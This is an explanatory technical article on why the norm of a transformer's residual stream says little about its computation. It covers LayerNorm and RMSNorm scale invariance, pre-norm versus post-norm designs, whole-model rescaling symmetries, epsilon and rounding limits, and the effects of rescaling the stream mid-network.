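# Why the norm of a transformer's residual stream says little about what the model is doing

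## The residual stream, its norm and the normalization step

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running vector for a token its residual stream. The norm of the residual stream is the Euclidean length of that vector.

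The norm is easy to measure, since it is one number per token per layer, and it varies between prompts, between the tokens of one prompt and between layers. In the design that most open models use, every layer divides out the length of its input before doing anything else. This makes it much harder to interpret a longer vector as a sign that the model is doing more processing or has entered some special mode.

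### One token's path through the model

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and a model has to supply the next token. The prediction comes from the residual stream of the last token, "is". In a typical current model that stream goes through these steps:

1. The model looks up "is" in a table that holds one learned vector, an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. This embedding is the starting value of the stream.
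2. The first block of the network makes a copy of the stream and normalizes the copy, which brings it to a standard size. The stream itself stays as it was.
3. An attention unit takes the normalized copy for "is" and the normalized copies for the earlier tokens, and computes a weighted sum of information from all of them. This is how "France" can affect what happens at "is".
4. The model adds the attention unit's output to the stream.
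5. The block makes a fresh normalized copy of the updated stream and feeds it to an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. The model adds the MLP's output to the stream as well.
6. The remaining blocks repeat steps 2 to 5, each with its own weights.
7. After the last block the model normalizes the stream one final time and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding. This gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and "Paris" should come out near the top.

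Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks and residual streams of 4,096 numbers (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024, *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*).

An attention unit or an MLP is a sublayer, so a block has two of them. The vector that a sublayer adds to the stream is its write. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the steps as four equations per block, and these collapse into one rule that holds for every sublayer:

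x(l+1) = x(l) + F(N(x(l)))

Here x(l) is the stream before sublayer l, N is the normalization, F is the function the sublayer computes, and F(N(x(l))) is the write. The index counts sublayers, so Llama 3 8B applies the rule 64 times. The notation doesn't show that an attention sublayer also takes in the normalized streams of earlier tokens.

Applying the rule from start to finish gives a final stream equal to the embedding plus the sum of all the writes, each with a weight of one. A sublayer cannot delete what an earlier one wrote and can at most add a vector that points the opposite way. Csordás and colleagues interpret writes that point against the stream as this kind of erasure.

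### Length, direction and the two normalization formulas

For a vector x with d entries, the norm is

‖x‖ = √(Σ xᵢ²)

and the direction is x / ‖x‖, the same vector scaled to length one. The vector (4, 2, 0, 2) has norm √24, about 4.90, and direction (0.82, 0.41, 0, 0.41). Length and direction together determine the vector completely, so any change to a stream is a change of length, a change of direction or both.

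Language models use one of two normalization formulas. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one, LayerNorm. It takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the entries of a single vector:

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ  and  σ² = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + bᵢ

The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors with one entry per coordinate. After training, they are the same for every token and prompt. The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) puts it under the square root, as here, with 10⁻⁶ as an example value, while *Introduction to Transformers* (Xiao and Zhu, 2023) adds it to σ. The choice makes a negligible difference for a vector of ordinary size.

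Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the newer formula, RMSNorm. It drops the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((1/d) Σ xⱼ² + ε)

The number below the fraction line is the normalization scale. Under RMSNorm, if one ignores ε, it is simply ‖x‖/√d, the norm of the vector up to a constant. With gain 1, no bias and a negligible ε, the vector (4, 2, 0, 2) goes through the two formulas like this:

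| | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | the mean, 2, which leaves (2, 0, −2, 0) | nothing |
| Normalization scale | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
| Result | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82) |
| Norm of the result | 2 | 2 |

With gain 1 and no bias, either formula returns a vector of norm √d, whatever the norm of the input. Here d = 4, so both results have norm 2. Zhang and Sennrich describe the outputs of RMSNorm as lying on a sphere of radius √d. The RMSNorm result is the input rescaled to norm 2, with its direction unchanged.

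LayerNorm also subtracts the mean before rescaling, which Gupta and colleagues point out is the same as removing the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). This matters a lot in the example, where the removed part is (2, 2, 2, 2), with norm 4, and the remainder has norm 2.83. It seems to matter little in real models. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that on average the streams already have almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1). They also found that gain and bias change the norm of the normalized vector only slightly.

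Zhang and Sennrich had hypothesized that LayerNorm works because of the rescaling and that the centering could be dropped. On a recurrent network for English–German translation, RMSNorm came within 0.2 points of LayerNorm on two test sets in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. It also cut the time for a thousand training steps from 665 seconds to 501. GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM use LayerNorm, according to *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026). The paper lists 25 LayerNorm layers for GPT-2, which matches the path above: two for each of the 12 blocks of the smallest version and one before the unembedding. The field has since largely moved to RMSNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the later families that use it.

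### Pre-norm and post-norm

In the update rule above, the normalization sits on a side branch in front of the sublayer, and the stream itself passes by untouched. This is the pre-norm design. The original transformer of 2017 had the normalization on the main path instead:

x(l+1) = N(x(l) + F(x(l)))

In a post-norm transformer, each sublayer takes the stream directly as input, and the normalization is applied after the sublayer's output is added to the stream. The stream therefore has a fixed norm after every step, apart from the effects of the gain and bias, which leaves little variation to study. In a pre-norm model, nothing resets the stream's norm, and it tends to grow with depth.

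Post-norm lost ground because it is harder to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that in a freshly initialized post-norm model the gradients (the quantities that tell the training procedure how to adjust each weight) are large near the output, so taking large steps from the start makes training unstable. The usual remedy is warm-up, a period in which the step size rises slowly from near zero. Without warm-up, their post-norm model for German–English translation scored 8.45 on BLEU, against about 34 with it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without warm-up. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared the two designs over many random training settings, in models of 4 million to 134 million parameters, and found post-norm harder to tune throughout. *KiteNorm* (2026) reviews several attempts to revive post-norm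 and reports that KEEL, one of the latest, still does worse than strong pre-norm models in its own tests.

Pre-norm is now the usual choice for language models, as *GeoNorm* (2026) and *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) both note. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, the two families that Csordás and colleagues analyze, follow the update rule exactly. Some open models do not:

- Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, normalizes the output of each sublayer just before adding it, and leaves the input alone. Its sublayers therefore read the stream at its raw length. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, found that training such models always broke down unless they also normalized the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to set its weights.
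- Trinity Large normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).
- Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, replaces the plain sum by what *Kimi K3* (2026) calls Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula. Each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier outputs, with weights that the model computes afresh for each token, and normalizes that average before using it. To save memory K3 groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks, so that, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) works out, a layer chooses among at most nine vectors.
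- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel streams per token. Learned matrices mix the streams between layers, and a constraint on these matrices ensures that the mixing step cannot enlarge them.

The plain rule is the right starting point for most open models, but anyone measuring norms in Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4 first has to decide which vector to call the stream. Olmo 3 has an ordinary stream, but its sublayers do not normalize what they read from it, so arguments that rely on that normalization do not carry over directly.

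### Two senses of "signal"

Suppose a researcher measures the residual stream's norm at the twentieth block of a pre-norm model and gets an average of 60 on arithmetic problems and 50 on small talk (the numbers are invented). Has anything the model uses changed? The same question applies when the norm differs between two tokens of a prompt or between two layers.

Whether the norm is a signal depends on what "signal" means. In the observer's sense, a signal is any quantity that correlates with behavior. The researcher can use the norm this way. Given a new prompt with a norm of 61, she would guess arithmetic, and she would mostly be right if the two groups overlap little. The hour at which a prompt arrives might also qualify, if people ask for homework help in the evening, even though the network has no access to a clock. In the causal sense, a signal is a quantity that the model's computation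 depends on, so changing it while holding everything else fixed changes the output.

A quantity can be a signal in one sense but not the other. The bias of a LayerNorm is identical for every prompt, so it is useless for telling prompts apart, yet deleting it would generally change the output. The norm could be the reverse case. A write that lengthens the stream usually changes its direction too, because the two rarely point the same way. If arithmetic prompts trigger a large write, both the length and the direction of the stream change, and the later sublayers may depend only on the direction. The norm would then track arithmetic quite well but have no effect of its own.

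Csordás and colleagues both measured the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B and intervened on it, mostly using ten grade-school math problems. They divided the norm of each write by the norm of the stream it joined, and this ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network. They then skipped one layer at a time and recorded what happened to the writes of later layers and to the final prediction. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, as the small ratios suggested, but it changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. The ratios alone could not have shown that these layers have little influence on later layers but still matter to the prediction.

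Part of the causal question about the norm can be answered without an experiment. A sublayer in a pre-norm model receives N(x), not x, so the length of the stream can affect what that sublayer computes only if N(x) still depends on that length after the division in the LayerNorm or RMSNorm formula.

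## Why each block sees the direction of the stream and not its length

Apart from the small constant ε, the length cancels completely. Set ε to zero, take any positive number a and multiply every entry of x by it. The root mean square grows by the same factor:

RMS(ax) = √((1/d) Σ a²xᵢ²) = a · RMS(x)

The factor a therefore appears both above and below the fraction line of RMSNorm, and drops out:

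RMSNorm(ax)ᵢ = gᵢ · axᵢ / (a · RMS(x)) = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x) = RMSNorm(x)ᵢ

Zhang and Sennrich gave this argument when they proposed RMSNorm. It also holds for LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before dividing by the standard deviation. The mean of ax is aμ, so the centered entries are a(xᵢ − μ) and their standard deviation is aσ. Dividing the entries by the standard deviation cancels a. The gain and bias are applied after the division, so they don't change this result.

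Multiplying the example vector (4, 2, 0, 2) by 10 gives (40, 20, 0, 20). RMSNorm then divides by √600 ≈ 24.5 instead of 2.45, so the result is still (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82). LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 20, to get (20, 0, −20, 0), then divides by √200 ≈ 14.1, which gives the same (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) as before.

The proof only works for positive a. A negative a reverses the stream's direction, so it flips the sign of the normalized vector. The zero vector has no direction, and without ε both formulas would divide by zero.

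*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) notes that normalized vectors all lie in a bounded set, so each sublayer's write has a fixed maximum size, however large the stream's norm is.

### Everything that reads the stream

A pre-norm transformer uses the stream in only a few places. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write out the block with its weight matrices, and adding the unembedding W_U gives the full list of readers:

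| Reader | Computation |
|---|---|
| Attention queries | W_Q N(x) |
| Attention keys | W_K N(x) |
| Attention values | W_V N(x) |
| MLP input | W_1 N(x) |
| Logits | W_U N(x) |

Llama's MLP has two input matrices instead of one, but both multiply the same normalized vector. Since N(ax) = N(x), none of these quantities changes when the stream becomes ten times longer.

Attention uses the queries and keys to set weights, then averages the values with those weights. The length of the stream affects neither the weights nor the values. For example, when "is" draws information from "France", the length of the stream for "France" doesn't change the weight "France" gets or the values it contributes.

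The last row of the table shows that the norm does not measure the model's confidence. A final stream of norm 600 gives exactly the same logits as one of norm 60 with the same direction, so "Paris" gets the same probability. A sublayer can still shrink all the logits together by writing along a direction that the unembedding largely ignores, but doing so changes the stream's direction.

*u-μP* (2024), which proposes a way of setting the scales inside a model before training, traces a constant factor through Llama. Linear steps such as the query and value matrices preserve the factor, but the normalizations before attention, the MLP and the unembedding remove it.

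Only the addition, x + F(N(x)), uses the stream at its full length. The length matters there because a write of a given size changes the direction of a long stream less than that of a short one. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, see this as a design defect. The norm can differ a lot between tokens, but sublayers don't receive it as input, so training can fit the size of their writes only to the average token.

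A sublayer might still infer the stream's length from its direction if one coordinate were fixed. Suppose that coordinate had the value 5 for every token. After RMSNorm with gain 1 it would be 5/RMS(x), which falls as the other coordinates grow, so a later sublayer could use it to estimate the length. This works only because the stream changes direction when the other coordinates grow and one stays fixed. If the whole stream were multiplied by 10, that coordinate would become 50, and its value after RMSNorm would stay the same.

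### The mean of the entries

LayerNorm discards the mean of the entries as well as the length. Adding 8 to every entry of the example vector gives (12, 10, 8, 10), and LayerNorm still returns (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). RMSNorm keeps the mean, so its output changes to (1.19, 0.99, 0.79, 0.99). So in a LayerNorm model, each block depends on the direction of the stream after centering. If a stream grew only along (1, 1, …, 1), its measured norm could rise while every block received the same input.

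How much this matters depends on how much of the stream lies along (1, 1, …, 1). The averages that Gupta and colleagues report over all layers and tokens show almost no such component in six of their seven models (an angle of 90° means none at all):

| Model | Normalization | Entries in the stream | Angle to (1, …, 1), mean ± standard deviation | Mean norm of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1,600 | 101.5° ± 3.2° | 237 |
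| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.6° ± 1.8° | 812 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.9° ± 1.8° | 78 |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 88.7° ± 1.7° | 111 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 89.3° ± 1.6° | 216 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 89.5° ± 0.15° | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 90.0° ± 0.15° | 12 |

The standard deviations are small, so the average of 90° is unlikely to come from large positive and negative components cancelling. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this is the result one would expect if (1, 1, …, 1) had no special role. The exception is GPT-2 XL, where the angle is 101.5° and the component along (1, 1, …, 1) is about a fifth of the stream's norm, though removing it shortens the stream by only 2%. Based on models of up to 8 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues conclude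 that subtracting the mean is redundant once a model has been trained.

The subtraction does leave a trace in LayerNorm's output. The centered entries always sum to zero, so every output y satisfies

Σ (yᵢ − bᵢ) / gᵢ = 0

LayerNorm's output therefore has the same component along the direction with entries 1/gᵢ for every token, so that component carries no information. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, computed this direction from the gains alone and looked for it in 14 language and vision models. In all nine LayerNorm models, with random weights, the direction of least variation matched the prediction to four decimal places. It did not match in the five RMSNorm models, as expected, because RMSNorm does not subtract the mean.

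### Rescaling the whole model

So far only the stream has changed length. If the writes change by the same factor, the model's output does not change at all. Multiply the embedding and every write by a positive constant c, again with ε = 0, and call the new stream x̂. At the start x̂(0) = c·x(0). Suppose that x̂(l) = c·x(l) at some sublayer l. The normalized input is then the same as in the original model, so the sublayer computes the same F(N(x(l))), and multiplying this write by c gives

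x̂(l+1) = c·x(l) + c·F(N(x(l))) = c·x(l+1)

By induction, every stream in the new model is c times as long as its counterpart in the original. The final normalization removes this factor, so the logits are identical for every prompt. The angles between streams and writes are also the same, and so is every relative write size (the norm of a write divided by the norm of the stream it is added to).

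Anyone with access to the weights can do this. They multiply the embedding table by c, along with any position vectors that the model adds to the embeddings. They also multiply the last matrix of each sublayer by c, and its bias if it has one. This matrix is the output projection W_O in attention and the down-projection W_2 in the MLP. Llama 3 8B has one embedding table and 64 of these matrices.

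The choice of matrices matters. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains why cruder versions fail:

- Scaling only the embeddings changes their share in the sum of embedding and writes.
- Scaling both the value matrix and the output projection multiplies attention's write by c².
- Scaling all the matrices of a Llama-style MLP changes its output in a way that no single factor can undo, because its activation function is not linear.

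Some models need a further adjustment because their embedding table also serves as the unembedding (tied embeddings). In these models, multiplying the table by c also multiplies every logit by c. With c = 2, if there were only two candidate tokens and their logits differed by 1, their probabilities would go from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing the final normalization's gain, and its bias if it has one, by c restores the original logits.

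The model's computation therefore doesn't determine the absolute norm of its stream. In the table above, the average norm is 12 in Llama-3-8B and 812 in GPT-Neo 1.3B. Multiplying Llama-3-8B's embeddings and writes by 67 would raise its average norm to GPT-Neo's without changing its predictions. Dividing each norm by √d to adjust for width would not make the norms comparable, because the factor c is arbitrary at any width. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B have the same number of blocks and the same width, but their average norms differ by a factor of almost four.

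Rescaling preserves the ratios between norms within one model, because c is the same for every token and prompt. If a model has norms of 60 on arithmetic and 50 on small talk, its rescaled version with c = 10 has norms of 600 and 500, and the ratio is still 1.2. The symmetry does not determine whether that ratio has any effect.

Even the growth of the norm with depth can be removed without changing the output, if the model may also multiply the stream itself between sublayers. Choose any positive number s(l) for each position in depth and use the rule

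x̂(l+1) = (s(l+1)/s(l)) · x̂(l) + s(l+1) · F(N(x̂(l)))

starting from x̂(0) = s(0)·x(0). The same induction gives x̂(l) = s(l)·x(l) at every l. *u-μP* proves a case of this in which the factors shrink so as to keep the stream at a constant scale at the start of training, and calls the finding surprising. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule in a large model, which divides the accumulated sum by the square root of the number of sublayers so far. As long as every reader normalizes its input, this division leaves the computed function unchanged in exact arithmetic. What it improves is the numerical behavior, since it keeps the stored values from growing.

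However, a model and its rescaled version would train differently. Differentiating N(ax) = N(x) with respect to x shows that the derivative of N at ax is 1/a times its derivative at x, so a gradient that passes back through the normalization shrinks as the stream grows. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, describe the scale of the stream as having almost no effect on the forward pass but a significant effect on the backward pass. They also continued training one model from a point near its peak, with and without weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The median size of the model's activations kept rising without weight decay, but fell by 11% with weight decay at a constant learning rate. The absolute norm therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

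### When ε and rounding matter

With a positive ε the cancellation is only approximate. If r is the root mean square of the stream, RMSNorm with gain 1 returns a vector whose norm falls short of √d by the factor

r / √(r² + ε)

With ε = 0.00001, a stream with r = 0.1 is about 0.05% shorter after normalization than it would be if ε were zero, which is negligible. A stream with r = 0.003 is about 31% shorter, so the sublayer does receive information about the length. LayerNorm behaves the same way, with the standard deviation σ in place of r.

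Llama-3-8B's average norm of 12 over 4,096 entries gives r ≈ 0.19 and a shortfall of about 0.01% at this ε. Individual streams can be much smaller than the average, most likely in early layers. *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions that its model's early-layer activations can be quite small because of how the initial gains are set, and that this did not interfere with learning.

The whole-model symmetry is also inexact because of ε, but replacing ε with c²ε makes it exact. Everything under the square root is then multiplied by c², so the factor cancels again. Otherwise, scaling up the embeddings and writes makes ε matter less, and scaling them down makes it matter more. Dividing those of Llama-3-8B by 100, for example, would make a stream of average length come out of the normalization at about half its proper norm.

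Rounding sets the other limit, because many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. To add two such numbers, the computer shifts the smaller one until the exponents match, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes how digits that no longer fit are lost. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) works out the threshold for small changes to weights, and the same arithmetic applies to the stream. An addition smaller than 1/512 of the existing value is always lost, and one of up to 1/256 is sometimes lost. For example, the available numbers just above 64 are 0.5 apart, so 64 + 0.2 gives 64.

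This rounding happens separately in each coordinate, so a small entry of a write can vanish where the stream has a very large value and survive elsewhere. The loss depends on the size of the write relative to the stream. Doubling the embedding and all the writes changes only the exponents, so the same digits are lost. Lengthening the stream without changing the writes pushes more of each write below the rounding threshold.

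Some developers avoid the problem by keeping the stream in a 32-bit format. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model that does this and converts each sublayer's output to that format before adding it. The rounding errors seem to be small in ordinary forward passes. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared the two formats in Gemma-4 and found that the vectors for a token typically differed by 0.3% to 1.3%, depending on the layer. A single rounding step accounts for at most 0.4%, and the measured differences include rounding inside the sublayers as well as in the additions.

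### Lengths inside a sublayer

The standard transformer design normalizes the input to each sublayer but does not normalize again before the sublayer adds its output to the stream. The lengths of the intermediate vectors therefore affect that output.

Attention computes its weights by applying softmax to the dot products of queries and keys. Doubling the length of a query doubles these products and concentrates the weights on fewer tokens, just as doubling the logits sharpened the prediction above. The output of an attention head is a weighted average of value vectors, which is long when those vectors point in similar directions and short when they cancel. The output projection is linear, so doubling a head's output doubles its contribution to the write. Doubling all the hidden units of an MLP, which are the inputs to its down-projection, also doubles the part of the write that comes from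 them.

Most weight matrices in a pre-norm block act on normalized inputs, but the attention output projection W_O and the MLP down-projection W_2 do not. Choi and colleagues state that every matrix does, which is too broad, and their own method handles matrices with a normalized vector on only one side separately. *u-μP* tracked the root mean square of each matrix's input during training. Most stayed level because a normalization comes directly before the matrix, but the inputs to W_O and W_2 grew considerably.

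The norm of an MLP's hidden units, or of a head's output, affects what the block adds to the stream. Some models remove part of this dependence on internal lengths. Qwen3, for instance, normalizes its queries and keys, so their raw lengths no longer affect the attention weights. In every pre-norm model, multiplying the stream by 10 doesn't change these internal lengths, because each block computes them from the normalized stream.

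### Post-norm models and normalized outputs

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out that attention gets a normalized input in post-norm models too, because the previous step has just normalized the stream. Unlike in pre-norm, however, each write is added to a stream whose norm the last normalization has fixed, so the write's absolute size determines how far it can change the stream's direction. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, calculate that attention's writes have the same relative size at every depth in an untrained post-norm model, while in pre-norm it falls with depth.

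The simple form of the whole-model symmetry fails for post-norm transformers. Multiplying the embedding and the writes by c does not lengthen the stream after the first normalization, so the larger writes would change its direction more. Keeping the output unchanged also requires multiplying the gain and bias of every normalization by c and dividing the matrices that read the stream by c.

Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes the vector added to the stream as the sublayer's output after a further RMSNorm. The length of the stream still doesn't affect what the sublayers read from it. Doubling an MLP's entire output no longer changes the vector added to the stream, whose size now comes mainly from the gain of the second normalization. The rescaling symmetry still holds, but the factor c now multiplies this gain,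 since multiplying the down-projection would have no effect.

The argument that each block sees only the stream's direction fails for Olmo 3, which normalizes each block's output but not its input. Olmo 3 also normalizes the queries and keys, which makes the attention weights independent of the stream's length, but it does not normalize the values. If the stream of one earlier token became ten times longer, its values would too, and they would dominate the average even if the attention weights stayed the same. In the MLP, the activation function is nonlinear, so a longer stream can change the proportions between the hidden units, and normalizing the output afterwards does not undo that.

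## What changes when the stream is made longer or shorter

Suppose a researcher stops a pre-norm model just before sublayer l, multiplies every token's stream by a positive number a, and lets the model finish with its weights unchanged. The later writes don't scale with the stream, so each makes up a smaller share of the sum if a is above 1 and a larger share if a is below 1. This differs from rescaling the whole model, where the later writes scale along with the stream and the output stays the same.

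### The rescaling identity

Call the changed stream x̃, so that x̃(l) = a·x(l). From there on the model applies its ordinary rule:

x̃(k+1) = x̃(k) + F(N(x̃(k)))

Now let y(k) = x̃(k)/a, which has the same direction as x̃(k). Dividing the rule by a, and using N(a·y(k)) = N(y(k)), gives

y(k+1) = y(k) + F(N(y(k)))/a

with y(l) = x(l). The final normalization removes the factor a too, so the logits are W_U N(y(L)), where L is the number of sublayers. The output is therefore the same as if the model had kept its original stream at sublayer l and divided every later write by a. Doubling the stream has the same effect as halving all the later writes, and cutting the stream to a tenth has the same effect as making them ten times as large.

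The writes in this formula differ from those in the normal run. Once the first write is added with a different weight, the stream has a different direction, so the next sublayer receives a different input and computes a different write. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point about interventions on the stream in general: the final stream is a sum of writes, but changing one write also changes all the later ones. The researcher therefore has to run the model, because recording the writes of a normal run and dividing them by *a* would give the wrong answer.

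The identity also implies that doubling the stream and all later writes together changes nothing. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, starting at layer 20. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest change in any logit was 0.000014. In bfloat16, the result drifted by about 3%, which Mazaheri attributes to accumulated rounding.

With a positive ε the sublayers behave as if ε had become ε/a², which matters only when a is very small.

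### When the difference appears

Sublayer l receives the same normalized input as before, so it computes the same write. The stream's direction first differs from the original when the model adds this write to the longer or shorter stream, so sublayer l+1 is the first to compute something different.

Llama 3 8B has 64 sublayers. Rescaling the stream just before the last one changes only how large that sublayer's output is relative to the rest of the stream. Rescaling the stream after that sublayer, just before the final normalization, does not change any logit.

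A researcher can also rescale the stream of one token, say "France" in "The capital of France is". For that token the identity holds as above, with each of its later writes divided by a. Every other token follows the ordinary rule, and its writes depend on "France" only through the normalized stream of "France". If the researcher rescales "France" just before the attention unit of block 10, the change spreads like this:

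1. The attention unit of block 10 receives the same normalized vectors as before, so its writes for all tokens are the same.
2. The model adds the write for "France" to a stream of a different length. The direction of "France" is now different, but no other token has changed.
3. The MLP of block 10 receives a different input for "France". It works on each token separately, so the other tokens still don't change.
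4. The attention unit of block 11 receives different keys and values from "France", and "is" can begin to change.

Rescaling "France" never affects the tokens before it, because attention in these models draws only on the current token and earlier ones. If the researcher waits until the last block to rescale "France", the prediction after "is" doesn't change either, because the last attention unit still gets the old direction of "France" and no later sublayer moves information between tokens.

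### A very long stream and a very short one

Adding up the identity from sublayer l to the end gives

y(L) = x(l) + (1/a) · (the sum of the later writes)

Each write has a maximum size because it comes from a normalized input. As a grows, the last term therefore shrinks to zero and the logits approach W_U N(x(l)). This is the logit lens at layer l, a common interpretability tool that applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to an earlier stream. Mazaheri treats it as the special case J = I of the readout W_U N(J·x(l)), where the matrix J approximates the average effect of the remaining layers.

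Suppose the stream has norm 100 and the maximum sizes of all the later writes add up to 400. If the researcher makes the stream 100 times longer, these writes can turn it by at most arcsin(400/10,000), or 2.3°, over the rest of the network. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* proves a slightly looser bound of this kind and calls the effect "directional freezing".

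This limit describes a model whose later layers have lost their influence, so it doesn't show that applying the logit lens at layer l reveals what an unmodified model is "going to" predict. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture gives no reason to expect this, because the remaining layers are not a linear function of the stream, and that only experiments can show whether the logit lens works.

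The freezing paper also looked for the effect in the text encoder of an image generator. A method called textual inversion teaches the generator a new word, such as a name for one particular dog, by fitting an embedding to a few photos. The fitted embeddings often had norms above 20, while ordinary ones have norms of about 0.4. Their streams turned by an average of 21.33° per block, against 33.52° for embeddings fitted with the norm held at an ordinary value. The two groups also differ in direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A norm about 50 times larger reduced the average turn by only about a third, perhaps because the writes in this encoder are large enough to add up to a length comparable to the embedding's after a few blocks.

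The opposite limit is easier to describe with x̃ itself. After sublayer l, the stream is a·x(l) + F(N(x(l))). As a approaches zero, the first term disappears, leaving only the write of sublayer l, to which the later sublayers add theirs. Information from the embedding and earlier writes survives only as far as sublayer l carried it into its own write. If sublayer l is an attention unit, for instance, the stream of "is" might still contain something about France but have lost most of what the model had computed about "is".

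If ε is positive, shrinking the stream eventually removes even this information. When the stream is so short that ε dominates the denominator of the normalization, the normalized stream is close to zero, so sublayer l computes almost the same write for every prompt.

Training alone can bring a model close to the small-stream limit. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) studied transformers on a task with 3D shapes in which the scale of the input should not affect the answer. A model made only of normalization and attention, with no stream to add to, easily learned to ignore scale. In a full transformer, the stream carries the scale of the input forward, and the trained model compensated by using attention to add vectors longer than the stream itself.

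### How far a write turns the stream

Let n be the norm of the stream, m the norm of a write, and φ the angle between them. Only the part of the write perpendicular to the stream, m·sin φ, turns it. The rest lengthens or shortens it. If the researcher first multiplies the stream by a, the write turns it by an angle θ with

tan θ = m·sin φ / (a·n + m·cos φ)

This formula holds as long as the denominator is positive. For a perpendicular write it reduces to tan θ = m/(a·n). If the stream has norm 100 and the write is perpendicular with norm 10, the angles are:

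| Factor a | Norm of the stream | Turn | Change from the normal turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.6° | −5.1° |
| 2 | 200 | 2.9° | −2.8° |
| 1 | 100 | 5.7° | none |
| 1/2 | 50 | 11.3° | +5.6° |
| 1/10 | 10 | 45° | +39.3° |
| 1/100 | 1 | 84.3° | +78.6° |

Shortening the stream changes its direction after a write more than lengthening it does. Lengthening it removes at most the 5.7° turn that the write would have caused, while making it very short can leave it almost 80° from the direction it would otherwise have had. The effect can be larger when the write points directly against the stream. Such a write, with norm 10, normally shortens a stream of norm 100 to 90 without turning it, but if the researcher has cut the stream to norm 5, the same write reverses its direction.

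The same holds, at least roughly, over many layers. Suppose 20 more writes of norm 10 follow, all perpendicular to the stream and to each other, and ignore that rescaling the stream would change them. Together they have norm 44.7 and turn the stream by 24°. Stretching the stream can reduce this turn by at most 24°, while shortening it to a tenth of its length increases the turn to 77°. The sublayers in between would also receive inputs unlike those in training, so the real disturbance could well be larger.

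However, this asymmetry depends on the writes being shorter than the stream. If a perpendicular write is as long as the stream, it normally turns the stream by 45°. Doubling the stream's length reduces the turn to 27° and halving it increases the turn to 63°, a change of 18° either way. If the later writes together are much longer than the stream, as is likely near the start of the network, stretching the stream does more damage than shrinking it. Stretching the embedding by a very large factor a almost removes the effect of the layers, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the embedding.

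A rescaling also affects later writes less, because new writes soon make up more of the stream. *u-μP* gives a formula for the relative size of each write in a model before training, based on multipliers for the embedding, the attention writes and the MLP writes. If all three start at 1, doubling the embedding multiplier halves the relative size of the first attention write. After ten blocks, the reduction is about 6% by the same formula. The stream's direction still doesn't return to normal, because the embedding keeps twice its usual weight in the sum.

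*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) treats depth as continuous time, so that each direction moves smoothly over a sphere. It finds that changing where the normalization is placed changes the velocities only by a speed factor. In a pre-norm model, the speed is inversely proportional to the norm of the stream, so a stream twice as long turns half as fast. In a post-norm model, the norm is constant and doesn't slow the movement.

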